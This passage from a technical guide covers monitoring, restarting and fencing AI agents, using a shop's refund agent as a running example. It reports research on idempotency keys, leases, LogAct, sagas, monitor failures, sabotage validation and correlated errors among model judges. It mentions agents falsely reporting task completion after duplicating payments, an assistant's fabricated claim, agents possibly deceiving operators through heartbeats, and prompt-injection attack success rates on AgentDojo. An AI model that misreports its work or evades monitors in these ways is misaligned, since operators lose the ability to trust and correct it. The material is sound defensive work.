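Without probes, an isolated agent could never return, because it would produce nothing to review. Once it has been isolated for ten tasks, the agent becomes eligible for a probe, in which a neighbour sends it the next suitable real task. A committee reviews the result before it is used, so a bad answer does little harm. Using real work also avoids giving the agent a test it could recognise.

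### What the MeshHeal results support

Chen and colleagues tested six agents on three benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. Halfway through, they degraded two of the agents by replacing their model with a much weaker one. After the change, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly, using 51,000 tokens per task. The best competing system, Symphony, runs several plans in parallel and votes on the result. It answered 80.7% correctly, using 115,000 tokens per task.

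MeshHeal's lower token use is a more dependable advantage than its accuracy. In a separate test in which agents degraded and recovered at different times, the two systems were almost equally accurate, at 81.2% and 80.6%, but MeshHeal used less than half as many tokens. It isolated the degraded agents after an average of 8 and 12 tasks. After their original model was restored, they took about 45 tasks to return to normal.

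Detection was this fast because the simulated fault was large. On one benchmark, the strong model answered about 85% of questions correctly and the weak one about 20%. Two or three tasks are enough to tell them apart, according to the sample-size formula. MeshHeal also detected a replacement that reduced accuracy less, but none of the experiments tested a drop as small as 95% to 90%.

Eight scores are too few to reveal such a fall. Suppose reviewers scored every correct refund 1 and every wrong one 0, and an agent's neighbours had made no recent mistakes. Two mistakes in the agent's last eight refunds would give it a z of 2.5, enough to isolate it if both stayed in the window for two updates. But a sound agent with a 95% success rate makes two or more mistakes in about 6% of sets of eight refunds. The shop would need a window of hundreds of refunds.

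Comparison with neighbours worked better than the alternatives Chen and colleagues tried. With one pair of models, a fixed threshold wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, and CUSUM wrongly isolated two of them. With another pair, CUSUM missed one of the two degraded agents. Comparison with neighbours made none of these errors, though six agents are too few to establish an error rate.

The one serious weakness of comparing an agent with its peers is that it requires healthy peers. If every agent uses the same model and the provider degrades that model, the reviewers get worse too, and all the scores fall together, so no agent looks worse than the rest.

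### Two declines in the quality of Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults at Anthropic lowered the quality of answers from several Claude models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), they were:

- a routing error, which at its worst, in one hour on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4
- a wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted the output of three models for between a few days and just over a week
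- a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for the processor), which affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one fault in Sonnet 4 lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and detailed user reports helped to isolate the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks did not catch the problems and that Anthropic identified them only after numerous complaints. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

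A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect from the average success rate. Suppose a routing error lowers the success rate from 95% to 75% on 1% of requests. The overall rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that takes about 74,000 test tasks. If the operator groups the results by server, about 13 tasks on an affected server are enough. Anthropic could group results this way, but its customers usually can't see which server answered them.

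Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive, run them in more places and build better tools for investigating users' complaints. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests and was relying on still more evaluations. He has a point about the compiler bug, because a test that compares one calculation with its known result needs only a single run, while an evaluation has to separate the bug's effect from the model's normal mistakes.

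The decline in Claude Code in the spring of 2026, mentioned earlier, came from three changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details:

| Change | In effect | Why Anthropic didn't catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed only slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | It affected only resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions |
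| An instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | The evaluations used in several weeks of testing showed no decline |

A broader set of evaluations later showed that the word limit had caused a 3% drop on one of them. If the refund agent fell from 95% to 92%, the shop would need about 380 test tasks to detect the change, and those tasks would have to include the kind of work affected. An hourly probe of the model's probabilities would have missed the drop because the model service was unaffected, so a customer has to test the whole agent, including its harness.

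An agent's logs can give an earlier sign. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing straight away. The shop could watch for a similar shift by counting how often the agent reads the policy before it pays, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Agents can change their habits without getting worse, so such a shift is a reason to run the test tasks.

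Anthropic now requires a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and more of its staff will use the same version as customers. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. That period has to be long enough to collect the results needed to detect a drop in quality. If the shop tries a new prompt on 10% of its refunds, it gets 100 results a day, so it needs a day and a half to detect a fall to 90% and almost four days to detect a fall to 92%.

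## Acting on a failed check: restart, isolation and undoing

When a check fails, operators of ordinary services usually try a restart first, and it works for three reasons. A web server keeps little of value in its own memory, because the orders and payments are in a database. Customers can repeat a failed request, for example by reloading a page. Many faults, such as a stuck lock or a slow memory leak, are transient, so a fresh copy of the program runs normally. AI agents meet these conditions only in part.

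### Supervision trees

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems, has the best-known rules for restarting. An Erlang program consists of many small processes. Some of them are supervisors, which start other processes, watch them and restart them when they fail. A supervisor can also watch other supervisors, which produces a tree. Erlang/OTP's *OTP Design Principles* describes three restart scopes:

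| Setting | What the supervisor restarts after one failure | Possible use at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `one_for_one` | Only the failed process | Refund runs that don't affect each other |
| `rest_for_one` | The failed process and all that started after it | A policy reader and the runs that rely on it |
| `one_for_all` | Every process under that supervisor | Processes that share one set of data |

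Each supervisor also has a restart limit, as in this example:

```erlang
#{strategy => one_for_one, intensity => 5, period => 30}
```

This supervisor allows up to five restarts in 30 seconds. If a sixth is needed in that time, it stops all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts that whole branch or stops too, so a fault that restarts can't clear moves up the tree instead of causing restarts forever.

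Restart limits multiply from level to level. If two levels each allow 10 restarts, a broken process at the bottom restarts 100 times. The shop's agent reads 38,000 tokens in a normal refund run, so 100 repeats would take 3.8 million, a tenth of its daily total. But Erlang's default limit of one restart in 5 seconds would never stop the restarts of a run that takes two minutes to fail. The shop should instead count the attempts at each refund request. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), a design for organisations made up of agents, provisionally allows three attempts before the case goes to the next level with the evidence collected so far.

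### What a restart does to an agent

Restarting an agent discards a contaminated context, a benefit that most programs don't get from a restart. If the refund agent misreads an order early in a run, every later step may build on the mistake, and asking the agent to reconsider leaves the mistake in its context. Zhu proposes starting a new run from the last accepted checkpoint, with outside evidence of the error and a narrower task. The design is a prototype that Zhu has tried only in small tests.

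Restarting an agent also loses its unfinished work. This hardly matters if the agent is processing a refund, but it does if the agent is six hours into a software project. A harness can reduce the loss by keeping the recorded tool results and discarding the conclusions the model drew from them.

Whether a second attempt helps depends on the fault. Zhu would retry a tool that timed out, refer a missing permission to someone who can grant it, and stop work altogether if a fault affects many groups of agents. Agents' results also vary from run to run, so a second attempt can succeed even if nothing else has changed. Retrying is safe only if the failed attempt has not already acted on the world.

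Restarting an agent cannot undo an email or a payment it has already sent. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that crashes just after making a bank transfer. The agent's framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, but the bank's records still show the transfer. The model then generates a new reference number for the same transfer, so the bank accepts the request as a second transfer.

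### One refund, two payments

A supervisor can cause the same error without any crash. Suppose the shop owes a customer £40 on a £100 order:

1. At 10:00:00, run A asks the payment service to pay £40. The service is overloaded and doesn't answer.
2. At 10:02:00, the monitor marks run A as stalled, and the supervisor starts run B.
3. At 10:02:30, run B looks for an earlier payment, finds none and pays £40.
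4. At 10:03:00, the service reaches run A's request and pays another £40.

A rule that refunds may not exceed the order's price would not catch this, since £80 is less than £100.

Run B did check before it paid. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't prevent double payments if nobody knows how long a request may take. Suppose the service never received run A's request. To finish the job, run B must eventually send a new one. Now suppose instead that run A's request is still in progress. Run B can't tell this from the first case until that request completes, so it sends its own request at the same moment and the customer gets two payments. If the service guarantees that every request completes within Δ seconds, and payments take up to λ seconds to appear in its records, run B can wait Δ + λ seconds and then trust the records.

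A request key (or idempotency key) removes the need to wait by giving each request a unique label, which the caller attaches. The service carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. If runs A and B use the same key, the customer gets £40 whichever request arrives first.

Li tested agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The table shows how often four models duplicated an action, first when few of the services accepted keys and then when all of them did:

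| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in progress when the agent gave up waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

These rates come from runs with a deliberate fault, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in normal use. The strongest models almost never duplicated an action when only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. They did little better than weak models when the network delivered a request twice, since they saw no error. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

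Waiting worked less well than keys when delays varied. With delays of between 40 seconds and 2 hours, a harness that waited up to an hour before checking got exactly one execution in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys, agents got exactly one execution in 92% of runs, in about one minute.

### Choosing the key

Every attempt at the same refund needs the same idempotency key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's ID, the action, its contents and a time interval. That works if one agent soon repeats its own call, but a second run with a different ID gets a different key, and both refunds go through. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from chosen inputs and returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours. If those inputs were the order number and the amount,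 a customer who returned two £40 items from one order on the same day would get only one refund.

The shop can avoid both problems by using the refund request's number as the key. The harness should attach it, because models don't do so reliably. In Li's tests of requests still in progress, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Li's billing service, like the payment company Stripe, also rejects a repeated key if the details differ from those of the first request. If run A asked for £40 and run B decides on £45, run B's request fails and a person can settle the amount.

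*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) shows that an agent that retries or recovers from a crash can reuse a single human approval, even if each permission it receives works only once. To prevent this, the system that issues permissions must keep a lasting record that the agent has used the approval.

### Leases and fencing

Keys prevent a second payment, but run A could still do other things, such as telling the customer that the refund failed. The supervisor also has to revoke run A's right to act.

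A common method is the lease, a right to work on something for a limited time. Run A renews its lease on the refund request while it makes progress, and if the renewals stop, the supervisor may give the request to run B. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an expired lease does not mean the old worker has stopped. Kleppmann (2016) explains how a program can pause for minutes and resume writing after its lease has expired. Checking the lease just before each write doesn't prevent this, because the program may pause between the check and the write.

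Fencing moves the check to the system that receives the write. Each new lease comes with a higher number, and its holder sends that number with every request. In Kleppmann's example, one client gets number 33 and pauses. Another gets 34 and writes to a storage server. When the first client resumes and sends its write, the server rejects the write because it has already processed a request with number 34.

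A payment provider doesn't track the shop's leases, so the shop needs a gateway between its agents and the provider:

```python
def pay(request_id, lease_no, amount):
    if lease_no < latest_lease[request_id]:
        raise PermissionError("lease revoked")
    return provider.pay(amount, key=f"refund-{request_id}")
```

`latest_lease` holds the highest lease number the supervisor has issued for each request. Once run B has a lease, the gateway refuses run A. The last line must still send the request's key with the payment, because run A's payment may have passed the gateway before run A's lease expired. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) likewise never treats a new lease number as evidence that the previous holder's action did not happen. The shop should put its email tool behind the same kind of gateway.

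Leases for agents have to be long. *Token Coherence* (2026) gives agents a 30-second lease by default to change a shared document, and reports that the lease can expire while the model is still writing, causing valid work to be lost. Choosing the length of a lease involves the same trade-off as choosing any timeout.

Cancelling run A through its framework is not a safe alternative to fencing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks. In all six, some tool calls took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through, which works only if no tool can bypass it.

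### LogAct: recording the intention first

Fencing stops the old run, but the new one still has to find out how far the old one got. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, a system built at Meta, have every agent record each action in a shared log before carrying it out. Four separate components take turns:

1. The driver calls the model and adds the intended action to the log.
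2. One or more voters, which can be fixed rules or language models, examine the intention and add their votes.
3. The decider counts the votes and adds either a commit or an abort.
4. The executor carries out committed actions and adds the results.

The executor runs code that the model wrote, so Balakrishnan and colleagues isolate it from the voters and don't let it add votes. A new driver uses the log to fence off the old one. If the new driver announces itself in entry 9 and the old one adds an intention in entry 10, the other components ignore entry 10.

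At most one action can be unfinished at a time. After a crash, the executor does not automatically repeat an unfinished action but adds a notice to the log. The model then proposes steps to inspect the log and the outside world and to finish or reverse the action. The voters examine these steps too.

The refund agent's log would contain an intention to pay £40 but no result. Run B would know which payment to look for and could reuse its key. The log can't show whether the payment service acted, so Balakrishnan and colleagues also require either fencing at the outside services or requests that are safe to repeat.

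Databases have long logged changes before applying them, and they know how to reverse each type of change. Temporal and similar systems for long-running programs can replay recorded results after a crash, but developers must define the steps and any reversals in advance. An agent may run code that nobody has seen before, so LogAct relies on a model to work out how to recover. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee a clean result.

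One test of recovery used an agent that had to compute checksums for 2,000 folders. One run was unusually slow and had finished 1,184 folders when it was stopped. A recovery agent read the old agent's recorded intentions, counted the finished folders, found the slow piece of code and replaced it. After 31 seconds of preparation, it processed the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds without redoing any. This was a single run, and the recovery agent had been instructed to fix any obvious cause of slowness. Computing a checksum twice is also harmless, so the test provides little evidence about recovery from tasks such as payments, where repeating a step can do harm.

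Another experiment tested the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data that an agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent used an older model from 2024:

| Voters | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Fixed rules, with a model that can overrule a rejection | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

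The rules alone blocked too much legitimate work to be of much use. The 1.4% figure is probably too optimistic for new attacks, because a language model wrote the rules after studying this agent's runs on the benchmark. For refunds, a simple voter could reject any payment above the order's price, and the delay of a few seconds would hardly matter.

### Undoing completed steps

Some actions can be undone by another action. Database researchers introduced the saga in 1987 for long transactions that would otherwise hold up other work. A saga divides the transaction into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that undoes it. If a program books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

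*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to language-model agents by having a model plan the steps and their reversals. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the planning to the agent and puts the recovery in ordinary code. The software logs every tool call. After an error, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally uses the log to undo the completed steps in reverse order. The software reports its recovery actions to the agent.

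In the hardest test, the "Grand Rollback", an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that even two simple cancellations can go wrong.

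RAC has a more serious weakness for the shop. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. That is true of looking up an order but false of sending an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a safer rule. It classifies every action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. The refund agent's actions could look like this:

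| Action | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Save a note about a customer | Delete the note | Decisions that other runs based on it |
| Pay too little | Pay the difference | A delay |
| Pay too much | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the customer refuses |
| Send a wrong email | Send a correction | The customer has read the first one |

The agent should therefore make all its checks before it pays. It should email the customer only after the payment has settled, so that it has no email to correct if the payment fails.

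Few agent systems can undo anything. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works on agents that run and retain memory over long periods.

### Restarts in Wactorz

Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Wactorz*, built a system that applies Erlang's rules to agents. A language model writes small programs that run for months in homes or factories, for example to turn on a lamp when a camera detects a person. Each program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and saves its data outside its own process. A supervisor handles failures as follows:

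- If a program crashes, the supervisor restarts only that program, which reloads its saved data.
- If it keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, up to an hour, but never gives up.
- If the same error keeps occurring, a language model receives the code and the error message and rewrites the code.
- If the code can't run at all because it fails to compile, the system reports it to the user and doesn't restart it.

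Erlang's supervisors give up after too many restarts. Kasnesis and colleagues instead chose growing delays between restarts, because most outages end and a program that was no longer being restarted would stay down until someone noticed. Growing delays would suit a refund agent that crashes because the payment service is down, but not one that crashes halfway through the same refund every time, since each attempt might do something irreversible.

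The demonstration also shows the limits of automatic repair. A user asked for a counter that would divide by zero when it reached 10. The counter failed three times in four seconds, and the model rewrote the code. The counter then continued to 11 and 12 without losing its data, but it no longer did the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues write, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." They report one run of one scenario and no general success rate.

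### When the repair does harm

A repair can also damage healthy components. In the Azure case described earlier, the manager rebooted and then removed a storage server that was short of space. Huang and Li write that the removal forced the system to copy the server's data again and left storage fragmented. Both effects used up capacity on the remaining servers.

If ten servers are each 90% full and the manager removes one, the other nine must hold the same data and become completely full. They then begin to crash for the same reason. Removing a server makes sense when only that server is broken, but here all ten are short of space, and each removal makes the shortage worse.

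Agents can run into the same problem. If a provider limits the number of model calls, slow runs may look stalled. Restarting them adds calls, which slows the other runs until they look stalled too. The failing-open rule helps because it tells the controller to stop restarting agents and alert someone when many fail at once. The controller can also check whether each repair helped. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS that saves a checkpoint before each automatic repair and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse the repair.

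### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what failed, how likely the fault is to be real, and whether the shop can undo the harm of waiting. A rough calculation can help the shop decide whether to pause the agent. The refund agent handles about 42 requests an hour, so if each delayed refund costs the shop £1 in goodwill, pausing for an hour costs £42. Suppose the average refund is £40. A fall from 95% to 90% correct would cause about 2.1 extra errors an hour, worth £84, so pausing is worthwhile only if the chance that the fall is real exceeds 50%. If the suspected fault would send half of all payments to strangers, leaving the agent running for an hour would cost £840, and the shop should pause at a 5% chance.

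| Failure | Can the shop undo the harm? | Confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed heartbeat | No harm yet | Low | Continue |
| The agent reads the policy less often than before | Mostly | Low | Watch, and run the test tasks |
| The payment service is down | No harm yet | High | Pause runs that reach the payment step |
| The harness crashed before any payment | No harm yet | High | Restart |
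| A run stalled after requesting a payment | Unknown | High for the stall, low for the payment | Fence the run, then restart with the same key; without keys, call a person |
| One copy makes more mistakes than the others | Partly | Medium | Isolate it, and test it before it returns, as MeshHeal does |
| Every copy got worse after a new prompt | Partly | High | Undo the change by restoring the old prompt |
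| A customer received too little | Yes | High | Undo the error by paying the difference |
| A customer received too much | Only if the customer agrees | High | Call a person |
| Payments may be going to strangers | Hardly | Even if low | Pause all payments and call a person |
| The same request has failed three times | Depends on the steps taken | High | Stop restarting and call a person |

Software can carry out minor, reversible responses by itself. Zhu would let an agent make routine changes that are easy to reverse and have little effect, but requires a reviewer and a second approval for changes that have a large effect or are hard to reverse. Stopping a task is an exception, because any supervising agent may do it, even one that isn't allowed to decide what happens next. At the shop, a monitor could pause all payments at once, and a member of staff would decide when to resume them.

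## Testing the monitor and keeping it independent

A monitor that can pause every payment can itself fail. Staff soon notice a false alarm because refunds stop. But if the monitor stops working, they see no alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong.

### How monitors fail

Wu's record of silent failures in a personal assistant includes several failures of the monitors themselves. One watchdog was down for seven days after a text-processing tool on the production machine crashed on a malformed character and stopped the whole script. No other program was checking whether the watchdog was still running. The watchdog now updates a file while it works, and a separate job checks the file's age.

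That separate job can stop running too. The shop could have its last monitor send a short message every hour to an outside service that phones staff if the message doesn't arrive. The service should not share the shop's machines, network or accounts.

In another incident, the gateway that delivered the assistant's messages was down for nine hours, and three alarms failed:

- A filter that silences messages at night also blocked the channel meant for emergencies.
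- A program that checked the connection wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody.
- A restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked.

Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on the component it reports on. If the refund agent and the shop's monitor send email through the same service, a fault in that service stops both the customers' messages and the alert about them. The alert should go by a different route, such as a text message.

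A monitor can also run on time and test nothing. Wu's system had 67 checks that passed for months because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong place. A simplified version, with invented names, shows how:

```python
checks = [{"name": "refund within price",
           "code": "assert refund <= price"}]

for check in checks:
    exec(check.get("script", ""))
    print(check["name"], "passed")
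```

The check's code is stored under `code`, but the loop reads `script`. It finds nothing there, so it runs an empty string and prints "passed". An empty string can't fail, so the check would pass even if the agent refunded ten times the price.

Wu's daily audit had a related fault. It counted checks that failed but not those that crashed, so it reported that everything was in order when some checks had not finished. During the 60-day backup failure, the operating system blocked diagnostic tools, and Wu's system recorded their empty output as normal. A monitor therefore needs a third result besides "passed" and "failed" for when it could not check, and that result should also alert someone.

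### Breaking things on purpose

Wu discovered the 67 empty checks while adding a new one. Wu deliberately caused the fault the new check was meant to detect, and the check still passed. Wu calls this test sabotage validation and now requires it for every new check. The test also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

Engineers have long injected faults to learn whether a system survives them. Sabotage validation uses the same method to learn whether the alarm goes off. The shop could run these tests:

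| What the shop breaks | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stop the harness | The server marks the agent "unreachable" within 25 seconds |
| Make the payment tool hang | The server marks the agent "stalled" after about two minutes |
| Record a payment of £30 when £40 is due | The state check rejects the run |
| Stop the monitor | The outside service phones staff |
| Block the shop's email | The alert arrives by text message |

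The shop should run most of these tests on a copy of the system, so that no customer is affected. The copy needs the same settings as the real system, or a check that is broken in production may still pass the test. Each test should continue until a person receives the alert, because all three alarms in Wu's outage failed somewhere between detecting the fault and telling someone. The shop should also repeat the tests after changing the monitor.

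Sabotage validation covers only the faults that someone has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks that existed beforehand could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of fault.

Wu then asked whether the checks added after each incident would stop the same kind of fault from recurring. In 13 of the 15 cases they would, at least in large part. Wu and Claude, who built the checks, made these judgements themselves, but the contrast is plausible because a check is much easier to write for a known fault. New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, so the shop has to keep looking for them even when all its alarms work.

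### Programs that fail together

An operator might add a second monitor to catch what the first misses, but this helps only if the two tend to miss different things. Engineers made a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the results.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

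Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by computing the angle at one of the points, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every one that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then affected programs from both.

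Some earlier experiments had revealed shared errors but were not designed to test independence. Two others could have missed such errors, because a result counted as correct whenever both programs agreed. An operator who compares only the verdicts of two monitors will likewise miss the mistakes they share.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of the critics had misdescribed their work. The two researchers had written from the start that their result came from one small problem and did not show that the method never works.

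Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests came from five agent products, many models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected by chance. In 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent products, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

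Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. However, one very poor program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been 173. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs. Voting therefore removed the unusual mistakes but far fewer of the common ones.

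### Shared errors among language models

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one of their data sets, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

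The overlap in errors was larger between models from the same company. It was also larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much such overlap reduces the benefit of voting in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models, most of them now old, wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made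 almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest value allowed.

Panels of model judges have the same weakness. Statisticians express it as an effective number of judges,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

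*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, because they made some of the same errors. Varying the model family, prompt style or training run did not remove the shared errors. Even a unanimous verdict from such a panel is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

### What a second check adds

The same correlation shows how much the shop would gain from a second model judge. The judge in the earlier example misses 20% of the refund agent's false successes. If a second judge is equally good, the chance that both miss one is

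p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the 20% that each misses alone. The agent produces 23 false successes a day, or 690 in 30 days:

| Correlation between the judges | Both miss | False successes missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 50 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 71 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 138 |

One judge alone also misses 138. An independent second judge would catch four-fifths of those, but one with a correlation of 0.39 would catch only about half. The 0.39 figure comes from a different task and covers errors of every kind, so the shop would have to measure the correlation between its own judges.

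The second judge also adds false alarms. If either judge can raise an alarm and their false alarms overlap to the same degree, the number of false alarms rises from 95 to about 147 a day. At three minutes each, staff would spend another 2.6 hours a day to catch about two more false successes.

A different kind of check is usually a better addition. The state check reads the settled payments, not the agent's message, so confident wording can't affect its result. But it may still make the same mistake as the agent. Suppose one person writes both the agent's instructions and the code for `amount_due`, and confuses a calendar year with the past twelve months, as the agent did in the earlier example. The agent then wrongly refuses a refund, and the check approves the refusal. The shop can reduce this risk by having a second person write the check from the original policy, without seeing the agent's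 instructions.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers keep parts independent by looking for causes that could make several fail at once and changing the design to remove them. The shop can do this by listing what the agent and each monitor share, such as a model provider, a machine, a password, a database or an author.

The monitor's records also have to be independent of the agent. After the assistant accidentally silenced itself by writing to `HEARTBEAT.md`, Wu blocked its tools from writing to any file that the harness reserves for special uses. The same separation matters if an agent deceives its operator. The operator can't rely on good heartbeats from such an agent, so the evidence has to come from records that the agent can't alter, such as the payment provider's own list of payments.

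### Language models as monitors

Despite their shared errors, language models can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example from the system that stores the company's code. Anthropic's engineers merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. They assigned a separate copy of Claude, called a "superfan", to each of several components of the new system and gave these copies access to the system's measurements and logs. The engineers say the superfans detect subtle and new problems, and that ordinary alerts look "one-dimensional by comparison".

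The engineers kept their ordinary alerts. Their description of the superfans doesn't include the number of faults found or false alarms raised, and Anthropic sells the model it is praising. The description is good evidence that experienced engineers find such monitors useful, but it doesn't show how often the monitors are right.

Congdon (2026), a software engineer who quotes that description in *Agentic Monitoring*, gives a reason to expect good results. Faults often follow a new release or a changed setting. General measures of a service's health are too noisy to reveal many of these faults, and few teams have time to write precise checks for each change. An agent can read the changed code, work out what might break and write log searches specific to that change. Congdon's prototype found faults in systems he did not understand, though he gives no figures either.

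The main objection to using a model as a monitor is that it is unreliable in the same ways as the agent it watches. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability, including whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, had improved much less than accuracy. A model monitor may therefore flag a log on one reading and approve the same log on the next. Wu added a model that reviews the assistant's output every day. It found real faults, including a fabricated claim, but it also had a bug in a file path and wrongly reported that a complete text was cut off.

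Hochstein (2026) is more worried about agents that repair what they monitor. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, he predicts that some companies will let agents respond first to faults and that this will often work, but that eventually an agent will try to fix a fault it can't handle and make it worse. People will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, perhaps while it is still making changes. The prediction is not backed by data, but a small example occurred in Wu's system with no AI model involved. An audit program that also corrected the job schedule created the same duplicate entry three times, and Wu's audits now only observe.

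Fixed rules and model monitors have different weaknesses:

| | Fixed rules | Model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reading of the same log | Same verdict | Verdict may change |
| Faults nobody has thought of | Missed | Sometimes noticed |
| Cost | Almost nothing per run | Thousands of tokens per run |
| Errors shared with the agent | Mainly a misread policy | Also the mistakes models have in common |
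| Sabotage validation | One trial per fault | Many trials per fault |

The last row follows from the first. A rule that catches a planted fault once will catch the same fault again, but a model may have caught it by chance. To be 95% confident that a model catches a particular fault at least 80% of the time, the shop would have to see it succeed 14 times in a row, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04.

### Combining rules and models

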